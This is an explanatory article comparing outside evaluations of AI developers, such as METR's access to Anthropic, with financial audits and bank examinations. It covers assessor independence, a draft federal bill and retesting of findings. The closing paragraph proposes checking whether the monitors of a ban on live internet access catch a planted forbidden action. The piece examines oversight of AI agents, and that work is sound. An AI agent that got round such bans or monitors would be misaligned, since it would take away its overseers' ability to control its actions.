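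Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act could remove duties that developers already have or will soon have. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

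In September the leaders of several technology companies signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves. He described it as "morally binding", so breaking it carries no new legal penalty.

### How this compares with a financial audit

An auditor who attests to a company's financial controls follows a public standard that defines what to test and when to give an adverse opinion. METR and OpenAI's assessors are freer to investigate what seems most dangerous, which suits a field where the dangers are still changing. But they have no agreed standard for deciding when an agent safeguard is ineffective, and a reader can't conclude that a control works just because a report doesn't mention it.

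Auditors are also harder to restrict than AI assessors. If a company withholds evidence that an auditor needs, the auditor must refuse to give an opinion or withdraw. The company can't edit the opinion. An AI assessor denied evidence it needs can complain publicly if the agreement permits it, but the developer faces no automatic consequence.

A company pays its own auditor, usually for years, so the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. METR's policy has been to refuse payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes that incentive. But METR still depends on developers for access to their models and staff, and it could lose that access after a harsh report, much as an auditor can lose a client after an adverse opinion. Goodfire is a commercial company and may also hope to do business with the developers it assesses. An industry levy, paid to a body that chose the assessors,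 would make them less dependent on developers for income and access, though they would then need a legal right to that access.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is similar, but METR has no enforcement powers. Bank examiners can require a bank to fix problems, and their agencies can fine a bank that doesn't, though Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to use such powers.

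An auditor tests a company's controls again every year, so an unrepaired material weakness brings another adverse opinion. The greatest practical difference for AI developers is that no American law requires them to have earlier findings retested. Anthropic's regular risk reports and METR's continuing access make a follow-up possible, and the ban on live internet access would be a good place to start. A year after the ban began, METR could check whether it was still in force, how many exceptions staff had obtained, and whether the monitors caught a forbidden action that METR had planted. If Anthropic had lifted the ban by then, METR could ask what evidence justified lifting it.
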